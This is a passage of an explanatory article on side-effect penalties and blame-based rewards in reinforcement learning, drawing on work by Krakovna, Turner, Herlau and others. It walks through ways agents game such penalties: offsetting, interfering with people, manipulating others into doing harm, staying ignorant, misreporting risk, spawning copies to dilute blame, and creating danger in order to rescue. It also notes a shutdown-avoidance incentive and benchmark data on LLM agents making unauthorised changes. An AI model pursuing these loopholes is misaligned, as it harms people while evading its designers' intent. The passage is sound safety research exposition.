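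Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divided such a penalty into two parts. The *baseline* is a state of the world to compare the actual state with, and the *deviation measure* d is a number for how far apart the two are. At each step, the agent receives

r − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

where r is the reward for the task and β is the weight of the penalty. An outright ban on irreversible changes would stop a cooking robot from making an omelette, because it has to break eggs. With a weighted penalty, the large reward for the omelette can outweigh the cost of the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking into the vase do not outweigh the cost of the vase.

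The penalty should cover only the changes that the agent caused, since food spoils and people move things no matter what a robot does. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a test environment for side effects. They wrote that to give a full account of an agent's effects, "one must establish theories of causality and moral responsibility", which they considered well beyond the scope of their paper. In practice, designers use the baseline instead of such a theory. They attribute to the agent, and penalize, only the changes that don't also happen in the baseline.

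### Comparing with the starting state

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues showed a problem with this baseline in a small grid world that represents a sushi restaurant. A dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt, and a hungry human eats any sushi that reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt.

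Once the human eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent receives a penalty. The agent can avoid this by taking the sushi away before the human eats it. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour *interference*.

The size of the penalty depends on the deviation measure. Their main proposal, *relative reachability*, counts how many states have become harder to reach. Let R(x, y) be γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y and γ is slightly below 1. If the agent cannot get there at all, R is 0. The deviation is the average, over all states y, of

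max(R(baseline, y) − R(actual, y), 0)

Once the human has eaten the sushi, R falls to 0 for every state that contains it.

An older measure depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one. In another of the grid worlds, the agent must push a box out of its way, and it cannot restore the original position whichever way it pushes. With the older measure, the agent took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner, where it was stuck. With relative reachability, it took a slightly longer route and left the box movable.

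### Comparing with a world where the agent never acted

The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. It solves the sushi problem, because the human eats the sushi in that world too.

This is the but-for test applied to everything the agent has done, so it also fails in cases of overdetermination. If two robots knock over a vase at the same moment, and either one alone would have knocked it over, neither is penalized.

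The inaction baseline also creates a problem that Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. In their example, a vase is moving along a belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking it off. But in the baseline, where the agent does nothing, the vase breaks, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. After collecting the 50 points, the agent can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

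Relative reachability penalises keeping the vase intact because states with a broken vase are then a few steps further away. Offsetting disappeared when Krakovna and colleagues set γ to 1, so that the measure depended only on whether the agent could reach a state. But with that setting, the agent receives no penalty for any reversible change, however long it would take to undo.

### Comparing with inaction at each step

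Alex Turner and two colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing *instead of its last action*. The agent is penalized only once for taking the vase off the belt, at the moment it does so. After that, the baseline includes the intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines. These are the results for relative reachability with γ = 0.99, where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one:

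| Task | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | high | high |
| Vase on the belt | 0.98 | high | 0 | high |
| Box | 0 | high | high | high |

In the first two tasks, the agent behaved much worse with the wrong baseline than with no penalty. These results are also best cases, because the researchers picked the β for each penalty that gave the best behaviour, measured by a score hidden from the agent. A designer who had not foreseen the side effect would not have such a score to use in choosing β.

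The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the agent is never penalized. The usual remedy is to simulate two futures from each step, one after the action and one after doing nothing, with the agent inactive from then on in both. The vase breaks only in the future where the agent drops it, so the penalty applies when the agent lets go.

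The penalty still fails to prevent some delayed effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to go to the shop. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The simulation predicts this when the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized immediately, whether or not it later closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing means leaving it open, so the baseline now includes the broken vase and the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

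*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a deadlier version. Once a car has picked up speed, it keeps going if the agent does nothing. When it approaches a red light with a pedestrian on the crossing, the default outcome is therefore that it hits the pedestrian. The agent receives no extra penalty for running the light, and would probably be penalized for braking.

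Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that an agent penalized for side effects might conclude that the least disruptive way to drive is to take its hands off the wheel. Krakovna and colleagues note that on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that the ordinary inaction baseline is no safer if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

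Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both cases of offsetting, but only the first is desirable. The open door was only a means of getting to the shop, whereas saving the vase was the purpose of the task. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both. Krakovna suggested returning to the ordinary inaction baseline, which encourages both, and rewarding the agent for every step in which the task *stays* done. An agent that earned a point for each step with an intact vase would lose future points by breaking it.

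Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state. An agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

The dispute is partly about what a baseline should represent. A commenter on Krakovna's post asked whether it should distinguish good defaults from bad ones, since a default in which inaction kills someone feels different from one in which it kills nobody. Krakovna answered that a baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen. If someone would have died even if the agent had never been switched on, the death is not part of the agent's impact. This keeps duties out of the baseline, unlike the default action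 in the definition of harm, which can include a doctor's duty to treat. A robot lifeguard could therefore watch a swimmer drown without any penalty.

### Random events

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus for keeping possible later tasks achievable. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it, so it loses part of the bonus. They also formally defined when the agent has an incentive to interfere. It has one if some policy would earn more than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, when the reward for the current task is set to zero and only the bonus remains.

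Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi in every episode. When the bonus counted only tasks that would also have been achievable if the agent had done nothing, the agent never took it. In a version that estimated the bonus with a neural network, the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. That version was less reliable at avoiding side effects. In the hardest puzzle, with three boxes, the agent still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three when there was no bonus.

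They proved that the baseline removes the incentive to interfere if nothing in the environment is random. If something is random, the world could have gone many ways without the agent, and the designer has to decide which to use. In their example, a human walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not get in the human's way in those cases, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90%.

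Suppose the actual result is 1 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken. The penalty is the baseline's chance of an intact vase minus this result, with a minimum of zero. On average, the baseline's chance of an intact vase is 0.9.

| What happens | Penalty against the average | Penalty against the particular case |
|---|---|---|
| The human knocks the vase over and the agent stays out of the way | 0.9 | 0 |
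| The human would have knocked it over, but the agent blocks them | 0 | 0 |
| The human would have left it alone, but the agent breaks it | 0.9 | 1 |

With the average as its baseline, the agent receives the same penalty for the human's accident as for breaking the vase, and it can avoid the penalty for the accident by blocking the human. Using the particular case as the baseline solves both problems. This requires knowing what the human was going to do on that occasion. A simulator can provide this by reusing the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do so outside a simulator. Similarly, a clinical trial cannot show what would have happened to a patient who took the drug if they had not taken it.

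Wainwright and Eckersley had to use averages to measure side effects in SafeLife. The environment is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies depending on its neighbours, and a small disturbance can spread a long way. Some levels also contain objects that create living cells at random. To score an agent's side effects, SafeLife records 1,000 successive states after the agent has finished and 1,000 from a run in which it never acted, then compares how often each kind of cell occupies each position. In levels with random elements, two runs in which the agent never acts still differ by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. The trained agents were good at earning points but tended to cause large side effects.

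In a chaotic world, nearly everything eventually differs from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues point out that if a robot's movements alter the weather, a heavy penalty stops the robot from moving, while a light one may fail to prevent real damage. Better prediction worsens the problem because the agent can foresee more of the consequences of each movement. The deviation measure would have to distinguish a hurricane from an ordinary change in the weather, and that requires judging which effects are bad.

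### Effects that pass through other people

People are harder to handle than the weather because they respond to what the agent does. Turner analysed this problem before introducing the stepwise baseline, and called an agent *clingy* if it stops other people from having effects as well as limiting its own. The but-for test encourages clinginess. An agent might light a forest fire, persuade someone to light it, or start a long chain of events that leads someone to light it. In each case, the fire would not have happened without the agent. If the agent can foresee all of these fires and is penalised for each, it has a reason to control what everyone else does.

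Turner looked for a formula that would isolate the agent's own effects. Let effects(H, M) be the set of side effects that follow if the human uses policy H and the machine uses policy M. For a single choice, the agent pays for

effects(H, M) − effects(H, nothing)

where the minus sign removes every effect that also appears in the second set.

Over several turns this fails, because a human who sees the machine do nothing may behave differently. Turner first tried having the human in the second world, where the machine does nothing, act as if the machine had carried out its plan. But suppose the machine pushes a vase to the left, and the human then decides to break it. In the second world the vase hasn't moved, so the human, acting as if it had, cannot break it. Because the vase survives there, the machine is penalized for the human's decision.

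The final version takes the machine's actions one at a time. Let E(t) be the effects that follow if the machine carries out the first t steps of its plan and then does nothing. The machine pays for an effect if

- the effect is in E(t) but not in E(t − 1), for some step t, and
- the effect also happens when the machine completes the plan.

The second condition covers plans that would cause damage only if something interrupted them. A machine that pushes a vase off a table and then catches it breaks nothing, but the vase would break if the machine were interrupted before the catch.

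Turner concluded that this formula penalizes the machine for its own effects and not for the human's, because the push is already part of both simulations when the human breaks the vase. Krakovna replied that delayed effects go unpenalized for the same reason, as when a machine puts a vase on a belt that breaks it a few steps later. Turner agreed, and specified that both simulations should continue into the future. But the formula then seems to penalize the machine for the human's act again, because the human breaks the vase only in the future that contains the push. The formula does not distinguish a person from a conveyor belt, although courts do make such distinctions, as in the case of Anne's gasoline and Bob's cigarette.

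Turner thought that any rule on this point involves a trade-off:

- If the agent does not pay for what people do in response to it, it can avoid the penalty by getting them to do the damage, for example by threatening them.
- If the agent does pay, it can lower the penalty by restricting what people are able to do.

An ideal rule would penalize the agent for forcing someone at gunpoint to break a vase, but not if the person just happened to decide to break it after something the agent did. Turner saw no way to make this distinction without a value judgment about which kinds of influence are acceptable. One guess was that a solution might use something like the Shapley value to divide the effect between the agent and the person.

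Krakovna accepted the first half of the trade-off but doubted the second, because restraining people is itself a large effect, and an agent penalized for people's reactions might do better to avoid influencing them. Krakovna suggested that the conflict might instead be between preventing manipulation and preventing offsetting. The ordinary inaction baseline counts people's reactions, which discourages manipulation, but it encourages offsetting. The stepwise baseline avoids encouraging offsetting but doesn't discourage manipulation. Krakovna also pointed out that the formula must take the task into account, because in a vase factory, putting a vase on the belt may be the agent's job.

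Turner later stopped sorting effects by who caused them. The *attainable utility* measure penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. In the 2018 experiments, it gave much the same results as relative reachability, and both led the agent to interfere when the baseline was the starting state.

### Permission instead of a baseline

Most of this early work used simple agents on small grids. By 2026, agents built on language models were editing files and sending email for real users, and researchers had begun to measure the damage these agents do while completing tasks. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term *harmful success* for cases in which a coding agent completes a harmless task but also does damage, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. Users may not notice the damage because the task itself succeeded.

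The biggest change is in where researchers draw the line. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does not compare the result with a world in which the agent did nothing. For each of 201 office tasks, it lists the changes that the user authorised, and defines *collateral damage* as

changes the agent made − changes the user authorised

apart from a few routine bookkeeping changes. For example, an agent that has to cancel one meeting causes collateral damage if it cancels the whole series.

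Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, attempted every task. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of successful ones. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The 12.8% figure includes ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's email" when there are two, where the agent should have asked first. These runs automatically count as successful because they have no goal to fail. Without them, the figure for successful runs is 4.1%. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

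This method avoids most of the difficulties with baselines. A log records every change the agent made, so nobody has to work out what would have happened otherwise, and neither random events nor other people's actions can count against the agent. But because the log covers only the agent's own changes, an authorised email that provokes its reader into deleting a database causes no collateral damage by this definition. In Turner's terms, the method exempts human reactions, so a penalty based on it would not discourage an agent from working through people. It also measures disobedience rather than harm, so an unwanted comment counts the same as a message to the wrong customer. And somebody has to write the list for every task, work that general penalties were supposed to save.

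*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes doing nothing as the usual baseline for side effects. It also discusses a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to compare an agent's performance with that of one that always hands the decision to a human. As a baseline for side effects, this would work better in the winding road example, because the default would be a human driver instead of a crash.

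A sound penalty can still train the wrong behaviour. An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, and *RLVP* (2026) found that training on a penalty alone, without any reward for the task, reduced success to zero in every run. It recommends keeping the task reward as the main signal and penalising only the agent's actions, not its omissions. That makes training more reliable, but it means the robot lifeguard is again not penalised for failing to attempt a rescue.

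Raising the weight of the penalty may not help either. Many language models learn through GRPO, which takes several attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose seven attempts earn 1 point each, and the eighth causes damage and receives a penalty. After this rescaling, the eighth attempt scores about −2.65 and the others about 0.38, whether the penalty is 1 point or 1,000. *TAP* (2026) multiplied the penalties by 4 and by 8, and the agent still rarely checked for danger before acting. In groups where nothing goes wrong, the penalty has no effect, and training continues to favour the attempts that skip the check.

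*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do favours for one another, sometimes harming a team that is not present. A penalty for harming the absent team reduced the share of favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of requests granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the gain came from helping less. The paper also tested feedback given to agents after their changes broke another team's tests. One version listed every file edited in the last round, while another used counterfactuals to identify the code responsible. The results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep doing favours more safely. Counterfactuals are relatively easy to test in software, because one can undo a single change and run the same tests again.

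## Rewards that penalise being to blame, and the behaviour they encourage

A side-effect penalty lowers an agent's reward for whatever it changes. To penalise only the harm that the agent is to blame for, the designer has to build a test of causation into the reward. Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, tried this on a small problem about camping in a dry forest.

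### The camping agent

The agent earns 10 points for camping at a safe site. An unsafe site is easier to reach and earns 20, but a campfire there burns down the forest. An arsonist will also eventually burn the forest down whatever the agent does. The agent loses 100 points if the forest burns.

| Choice | Camping | Fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not camp | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Camp safely | 10 | −100 | −90 |
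| Camp unsafely | 20 | −100 | −80 |

The loss is the same in every row, so it cannot affect the choice. An agent trained on these totals learns to burn down the forest.

Herlau keeps the points for camping but makes the final penalty depend on what caused the fire. Let A be 0, 1 or 2 for the three choices in the table, P be 1 if the arsonist lights a fire, and F be 1 if the forest burns. Then F = 1 if A = 2 or P = 1. Both A and P start at 0, and once either changes, it keeps its new value. If the forest has burned by the end of the episode, the program finds every actual cause of the fire. It uses an older version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, under which unsafe camping counts as a cause even if the arsonist lights a fire too.

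The arsonist's fire is also a cause, but the agent should not be penalised for it. Testing whether the agent can change the probability that the arsonist strikes gives the wrong answer. If the agent burns the forest first, the episode ends before the arsonist acts, so the data would seem to show that the agent can prevent arson.

Herlau therefore measures blame by how much an act *hastens* an event. Let T(a) be the expected number of steps until the event if the agent does a, and let T⁺ be the longest that the agent could have expected to put it off. The degree of blame is

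B = 1 − T(a) / T⁺

Suppose the agent could have delayed its own unsafe campfire for 100 steps but lights it after 1. Its blame is 1 − 1/100 = 0.99. If the arsonist will strike in about 10 steps whatever the agent does, the agent's blame for the arson is 1 − 10/10 = 0. The final penalty is 100 points times the largest degree of blame for any cause of the fire.

The program stores T⁺ from earlier steps, so an agent remains to blame for an early mistake even if it acts perfectly afterwards. If the agent gets back to a safe state, the expected time becomes long again and the blame disappears. Herlau wants this result for a driver who is usually reckless but has an accident on a day when they are driving safely. More strangely, blame depends on the proportion by which an act shortens the time to disaster. Bringing a disaster forward from step 10 to step 1 gives a blame of 0.9, while bringing it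 forward from step 100 to step 91 gives 0.09, although the disaster comes nine steps earlier in both cases.

With this penalty, safe camping earns 10 points and unsafe camping about 20 − 99 = −79. Herlau trained 50 agents with each reward and tested each agent on 100 episodes, in which the arsonist had a 10% chance of striking at every step. The agents trained on outcomes averaged −80.00 by the original totals and those trained on blame averaged −90.01, so the second group had learned to camp safely. Their estimated blame was 0.989 for an unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the arsonist's fire. In a noisier version, where the agent's choice sometimes had no effect, these figures were 0.741 and 0.016, and the agents still camped safely.

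Agents learned which events they could hasten. Herlau supplied the rest by hand: the variables, the equation for the fire, the rule for reading A and P from the state of the simulation, their starting values, and a guess at how long an event would take if it had not happened by the end of the episode. The results did not depend much on that guess, but they did depend on the equation, which already includes the fact that a campfire at the unsafe site burns down the forest.

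### An agent that could have stopped the fire

Herlau's agent cannot stop the arsonist. Suppose instead that it can, but loses 1 point by doing so, and that its degree of blame is 1 for a fire it lights itself and 0 for any other fire.

| Choice | Does the forest burn? | Outcome reward | Blame reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp safely and stop the arsonist | no | 9 | 9 |
| Camp safely and ignore the arsonist | yes | −90 | 10 |
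| Camp unsafely and stop the arsonist | yes | −81 | −81 |
| Camp unsafely and ignore the arsonist | yes | −80 | −80 |

The outcome reward now works well, since the agent gets its best total, 9, when the forest survives. With the blame reward, the agent lets the forest burn because that gives it 10 instead of 9.

Herlau's formula would not limit blame in this way. It compares each act with the one that delays the event most, so once the agent can stop the arsonist, ignoring him counts as hastening his fire. If stopping him would delay the fire from step 10 to step 1,000, the blame for ignoring him is 0.99, and the agent's total is 10 − 99 = −89. The agent would therefore stop him. But the formula then makes failing to stop a fire as bad as lighting one. Because only the largest degree of blame counts, an agent that ignores the arsonist also gets no extra penalty for lighting a fire of its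 own. With these figures, the blame reward ranks the four choices in the same order as the outcome reward.

A designer who thinks that lighting a fire is worse than failing to stop one has to say by how much. One way is to set separate limits. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a robot that delivers packages across a bridge from which people can fall into the water. It sets one limit on pushing people in and another on people drowning. Setting the first limit at zero and the second slightly higher gives avoiding pushes priority over preventing drownings. If both limits are zero, the robot may have no permitted action when it can reach a drowning person only by pushing someone else in. The paper also questions whether rescue belongs among the limits, because a duty to rescue requires the robot to stop delivering and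 take up a different task.

### Responsibility in driving

Mu and Najib also study agents that care about responsibility. In their example, the two cars at the snowy junction each maximise

payoff − λ × share of responsibility for a crash

with λ = 10. Braking is worth 3 points to car 1 and 1 to car 2, not braking is worth 2 and 3, and a crash costs them 3 and 1. Mu and Najib look for a Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither car can do better by changing its own strategy alone. In their solution, car 1 brakes with probability 0.42 and car 2 with probability 0.625.

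These numbers do not follow from their own definition of responsibility. The formula in this example gives both cars zero responsibility when neither brakes, while the definition gives them 0.64 and 0.24. If we apply the definition and count each car's payoff whether or not there is a crash, car 1 always brakes and car 2 never does. Given that car 1 brakes, the totals for car 2 are

braking: 1 − 0.12 × 1 = 0.88

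not braking: 3 − 0.2 × 1 − 10 × 0.08 = 2

Car 2's share of responsibility for not braking is only 0.08, because car 1 will probably stop anyway. Car 2 would brake only if λ were above 24. So when one agent is careful, this kind of penalty punishes the other less for being careless.

*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) used responsibility to train simulated cars that merge onto a main road among human-driven ones. For each action a car might take, learned models predict eight possible futures, and the action's risk is the average cost of the worst two. The car's responsibility is how much the risk of its actual action exceeds the expected risk under a safer version of its policy. Lower risk to one car cannot cancel out extra risk to another.

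Responsibility does not enter the reward here. Instead, it limits how training may change the policies. If an update would break the safety limits, the program looks for a safer one, and cars with more responsibility have to reduce their predicted risk by more. To see what this adds, Teng and colleagues also trained a version that treats all cars as equally responsible. These are the results in heavy traffic:

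| | Episodes in which all cars merged safely | Episodes with a crash | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARGO | 31.0% | 4.7% | 22.0 m/s |
| CARGO with equal responsibility | 13.0% | 6.7% | 13.9 m/s |
| Best other method on each measure | 18.7% | 10.7% | 21.8 m/s |

Treating all cars as equally responsible made traffic much slower, presumably because cars that weren't causing the danger also had to be more cautious. In medium traffic, attributing responsibility to particular cars barely changed the rate of successful merges (50.7% against 49.7%) but cut crashes from 5.3% to 2.7%. Even the full system merged safely in fewer than a third of the heavy-traffic episodes.

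The comparison has the weakness that it assigns less responsibility to a habitually reckless car, because the program builds the safer policy from the car's current one. It multiplies the probability of each action by e^(−risk) and rescales. Suppose a car can choose between an action with a risk of 1 and one with a risk of 0. If it takes the risky action half the time, the safer policy takes it 27% of the time, so the car's responsibility for the risky action is 0.73. If it takes the risky action 99% of the time, the safer policy still takes it 97% of the time, and the car's responsibility falls to 0.03. CARGO also limits each car's total safety cost, so a reckless car would still face some correction, but responsibility would add very little to it.

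Designers can also build responsibility into a car's driving rules instead of its training. Researchers at Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in 2017. It defines safe distances and rights of way mathematically, and is meant to ensure that a car following its rules never causes a crash. One rule says that a car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, even if someone else created the danger. A reward that blames the camping agent only for its own fires includes no such duty.

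### Acting through others

An agent escapes blame if it fails to meet even one of the conditions for it. An agent that loses points only for blame can therefore gain by arranging an excuse and doing the harm anyway. Herlau's agents did not have the options described below, so the calculations show which behaviour would earn more reward, not whether agents would learn it in training.

Suppose the camping agent can persuade another camper to light the fire at the unsafe site, losing 1 point for doing so. If it is to blame only for fires it lights itself, it earns 19 points this way, compared with 10 for camping safely. A penalty on the probability of *causing* harm can even favour making the harm certain, as in Beckers's bombing case.

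People also delegate to avoid blame. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher let laboratory subjects choose a fair division of money, choose an unfair one, or delegate the choice to someone else. An option to punish then showed whom people held responsible. Delegating shifted responsibility to the other person, and the chance to shift it was a strong motive for delegating. A simple measure of responsibility also performed better than measures based on people's dislike of unequal outcomes.

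*Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) describes experiments in which people could delegate a choice to an intermediary who had only two options, both unfair. The intermediary therefore could not be punished for rejecting a fair outcome. People who acted selfishly through the intermediary still received less punishment, and earned more, than those who did so directly. The intermediary received more punishment than when the first person chose directly. This extra punishment disappeared if the intermediary could only start a random draw between the two outcomes, which suggests that people blamed the intermediary for choosing, even though the choice could not help anyone.

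Delegating to a machine seems to have a similar effect. Nils Köbis and colleagues published experiments in 2025 in which people earned more for reporting higher die rolls. Participants cheated more when an AI system did the reporting for them, especially if they could give it a general goal, such as maximising profit, rather than having to tell it to lie.

These findings complicate one proposed remedy. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* suggests that designers could learn the reward from human feedback instead of writing it by hand. But if people punish others less for delegating a harmful act than for doing it themselves, a reward learned from their judgments may teach an agent to delegate its harmful acts.

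Another option is to penalise the agent for foreseeable harm that it leads others to do. The agent would then lose 100 points for persuading the other camper. However, as Turner pointed out about side effects, an agent penalised for other people's reactions has a reason to control those people.

### Staying ignorant

Blame depends on what an agent knew, so an agent penalised for being to blame can gain by staying ignorant. Suppose a third campsite is worth 20 points and has a 20% chance of having dry ground. A campfire there burns down the forest if the ground is dry and is harmless otherwise. The agent can give up 1 point to check the ground, then go to the safe site if the ground is dry.

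| Choice | Full excuse for ignorance | Blame equal to the agent's own estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Check first | 17 | 17 |
| Camp there without checking | 20 | 0 |
| Use the safe site | 10 | 10 |

Checking first is worth 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 17. If ignorance is a full excuse, camping without checking is worth 20, so the agent does not check, and it burns down the forest one time in five. If blame is proportional to the risk, as in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, camping without checking is worth 20 − 0.2 × 100 = 0, and the agent checks. Partial excuses therefore reward ignorance only when they are larger than the agent's uncertainty justifies.

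This assumes that the agent's estimate is accurate. If the designer takes the estimate from the agent's own report, training can reduce the penalty by changing the report instead of the behaviour. An agent that reports a 1% risk loses 1 point instead of 20 and has no reason to check. It is safer to take the estimate from a separate model that the penalty does not train. CARGO does something like this, because its risk models learn only to predict what will happen. Another option is to judge the agent by what it would have learned from an easy check. It would then lose all 100 points whenever it skipped the check and the ground was dry. Skipping the check would lose it 20 points on average, which is again enough to make it check.

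Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang showed in 2007 that people sometimes prefer not to know how their choices affect others. When subjects could see what another person would receive, most gave up a little money to choose a fair division. In another version, the experimenters hid the other person's payoff but let subjects reveal it for free. Many did not look, and selfish choices became more common. Some people seem to behave fairly mainly because they would feel or look bad if they knowingly did otherwise. A reward function that penalises blame but fully excuses ignorance would give a machine much the same reason not to find out how its actions affect others.

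### Costly alternatives, exceptions and extra contributors

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, an agent's blame falls as the cost of avoiding the harm rises, so an agent can gain by raising that cost. Suppose a delivery robot can take a safe route or a short cut on which it is certain to injure someone. If it leaves on time, the safe route costs nothing extra, and the robot's blame for taking the short cut is 1. If it leaves so late that the safe route would cost 150 units in missed deadlines, and N is 200, the robot's blame is (200 − 150)/200 = 0.25.

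The designer can prevent this by applying the formula to the decision to leave late as well. Leaving on time would have avoided the injury with no downside, so the robot's blame for that decision is 1. This works if the robot could predict at the time what leaving late would lead to. It also requires the program to check every earlier decision that made the safe option worse, and on a long task there may be thousands.

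Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes a related problem called *norm avoidance*, in which an agent triggers an exception to a rule to escape the rule. In one version of Pac-Man, the player must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it to protect itself. Eating ghosts also earns points, so the player gains by walking up to orange ghosts. Alcaraz compares this to people who adopted dogs during the Covid lockdowns because dog owners were allowed outside.

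Alcaraz's remedy is to ask who triggered the exception. Roughly, the agent should not trigger it unless it has no other way to complete some other legitimate task. Even if something else triggered the exception, the agent should follow the rule if it can still reach its goal. A player cornered by an orange ghost may therefore eat it, but not a player that went looking for the ghost. Alcaraz thinks we can hold machines to this stricter standard because, unlike dog owners, they have no right to use a loophole. But who triggered an exception is itself a question about causation. An agent might get someone else to trigger it, and the designer would again have to decide whether that counts as the agent triggering it.

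An agent can also lower its degree of responsibility in Chockler and Halpern's measure, 1/(k + 1), by adding other contributors. Suppose any one agent is enough to cause a harm, and each agent that takes part earns 20 points but is penalised 100 points times its degree of responsibility. An agent acting alone has a degree of responsibility of 1, so it loses 80 points overall. If ten agents take part, nine would have to abstain before the harm depended on the remaining one, so k is 9 and each agent's penalty falls to 10 points, leaving it with a gain of 10.

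| Agents taking part | Degree of each | Total for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −80 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 10 |

An agent that recruits nine others, or starts nine copies of itself, turns a net loss of reward into a net gain without changing the harm. Dividing blame by Shapley value has the same effect here, because ten identical agents would each receive a tenth of the blame.

The designer could instead deduct the full 100 points from every contributor. Ten agents would then lose 1,000 points in total for harm worth 100. That would be a problem in court, where one party pays another. Penalties in training do not have to add up to the damage, so the designer can give up the efficiency condition. However, an agent whose contribution hardly mattered would then lose as much as the one that organised the rest.

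Herlau suggests adding intention as a further step, but making it a condition of blame would create another loophole. The camping agent does not intend to burn down the forest, because it would choose the unsafe site even if the forest were certain to burn anyway. If only intended harm were penalised, unsafe camping would therefore still be its best choice, worth 20 points.

### Creating danger in order to remove it

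A reward function that balances penalties for harm with rewards for preventing it can encourage a robot to create danger so that it is rewarded for removing it. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) gives the example of a robot nanny near a lake. A state in which the robot has rescued a baby is worth 0.5, and a state in which a baby is in the water is worth −0.2. If leaving the baby alone is worth 0, the robot gains 0.3 by pushing it in and then rescuing it, and can do this repeatedly.

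If the designer applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formulas to one act at a time, a robot can still be praised for rescuing a baby that it pushed into danger itself. The rescue deserves praise because it raises the baby's chance of survival from 0 to 1. If the robot is certain to succeed in the rescue, the push does not make the baby's death any more likely, so the robot is not to blame for a death.

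Yun and colleagues compare three ways to score a whole sequence of states. The first takes the average value of all the states. The second averages only the bad ones and counts the starting state as 0. The third does the same but counts a bad state for less each time it recurs. In these examples, the baby starts in the water:

| What the robot does | Average | Blame score | Blame score with discount for repeats |
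|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues the baby | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes home and leaves it there | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Rescues it, pushes it back in and rescues it again | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

Unlike the average, the two blame scores penalise the extra push. But they give a rescue a score of 0, which is still better than the score for walking away.

The blame scores also penalise repeated pushes too lightly. Under the second score, the first push lowers the score by 0.10, the next by about 0.03, and the one after that by less than 0.02, because averaging dilutes each new push. Under the third score, two pushes give −0.056 and three give −0.054, so the third push improves the score. Yun and colleagues list nine desirable properties and find that none of their three scores has all of them. No score could have all nine, because one property requires a single state to score 0 and another requires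 it to score its own value. A more serious failing is that none of the three scores makes each further loss larger than the last.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* deals with the same danger in its bridge scenario. Rewarding the robot for each person it rescues would probably teach it to push people into the water so that it can rescue them. Instead, the robot earns a reward only when the water goes from having people in it to having none, so it gains nothing by pushing in a second person while the first is still there. This reward alone would not stop the robot from pushing someone in once the water was empty, but the design also has a separate rescue policy, which takes control only when there is someone to rescue.

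Another remedy is to reward a rescue only if the person would have been in danger without the robot. In the inaction baseline, the baby that the robot pushed is safe on dry land, so rescuing it earns nothing, while rescuing a baby that fell in by itself earns the full reward. The designer should also reward the baby's safety rather than the act of rescue. Otherwise, a robot that sees a toddler heading for the lake gets more reward by letting the child fall in and then rescuing it than by closing the gate.

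### Combining blame with outcomes

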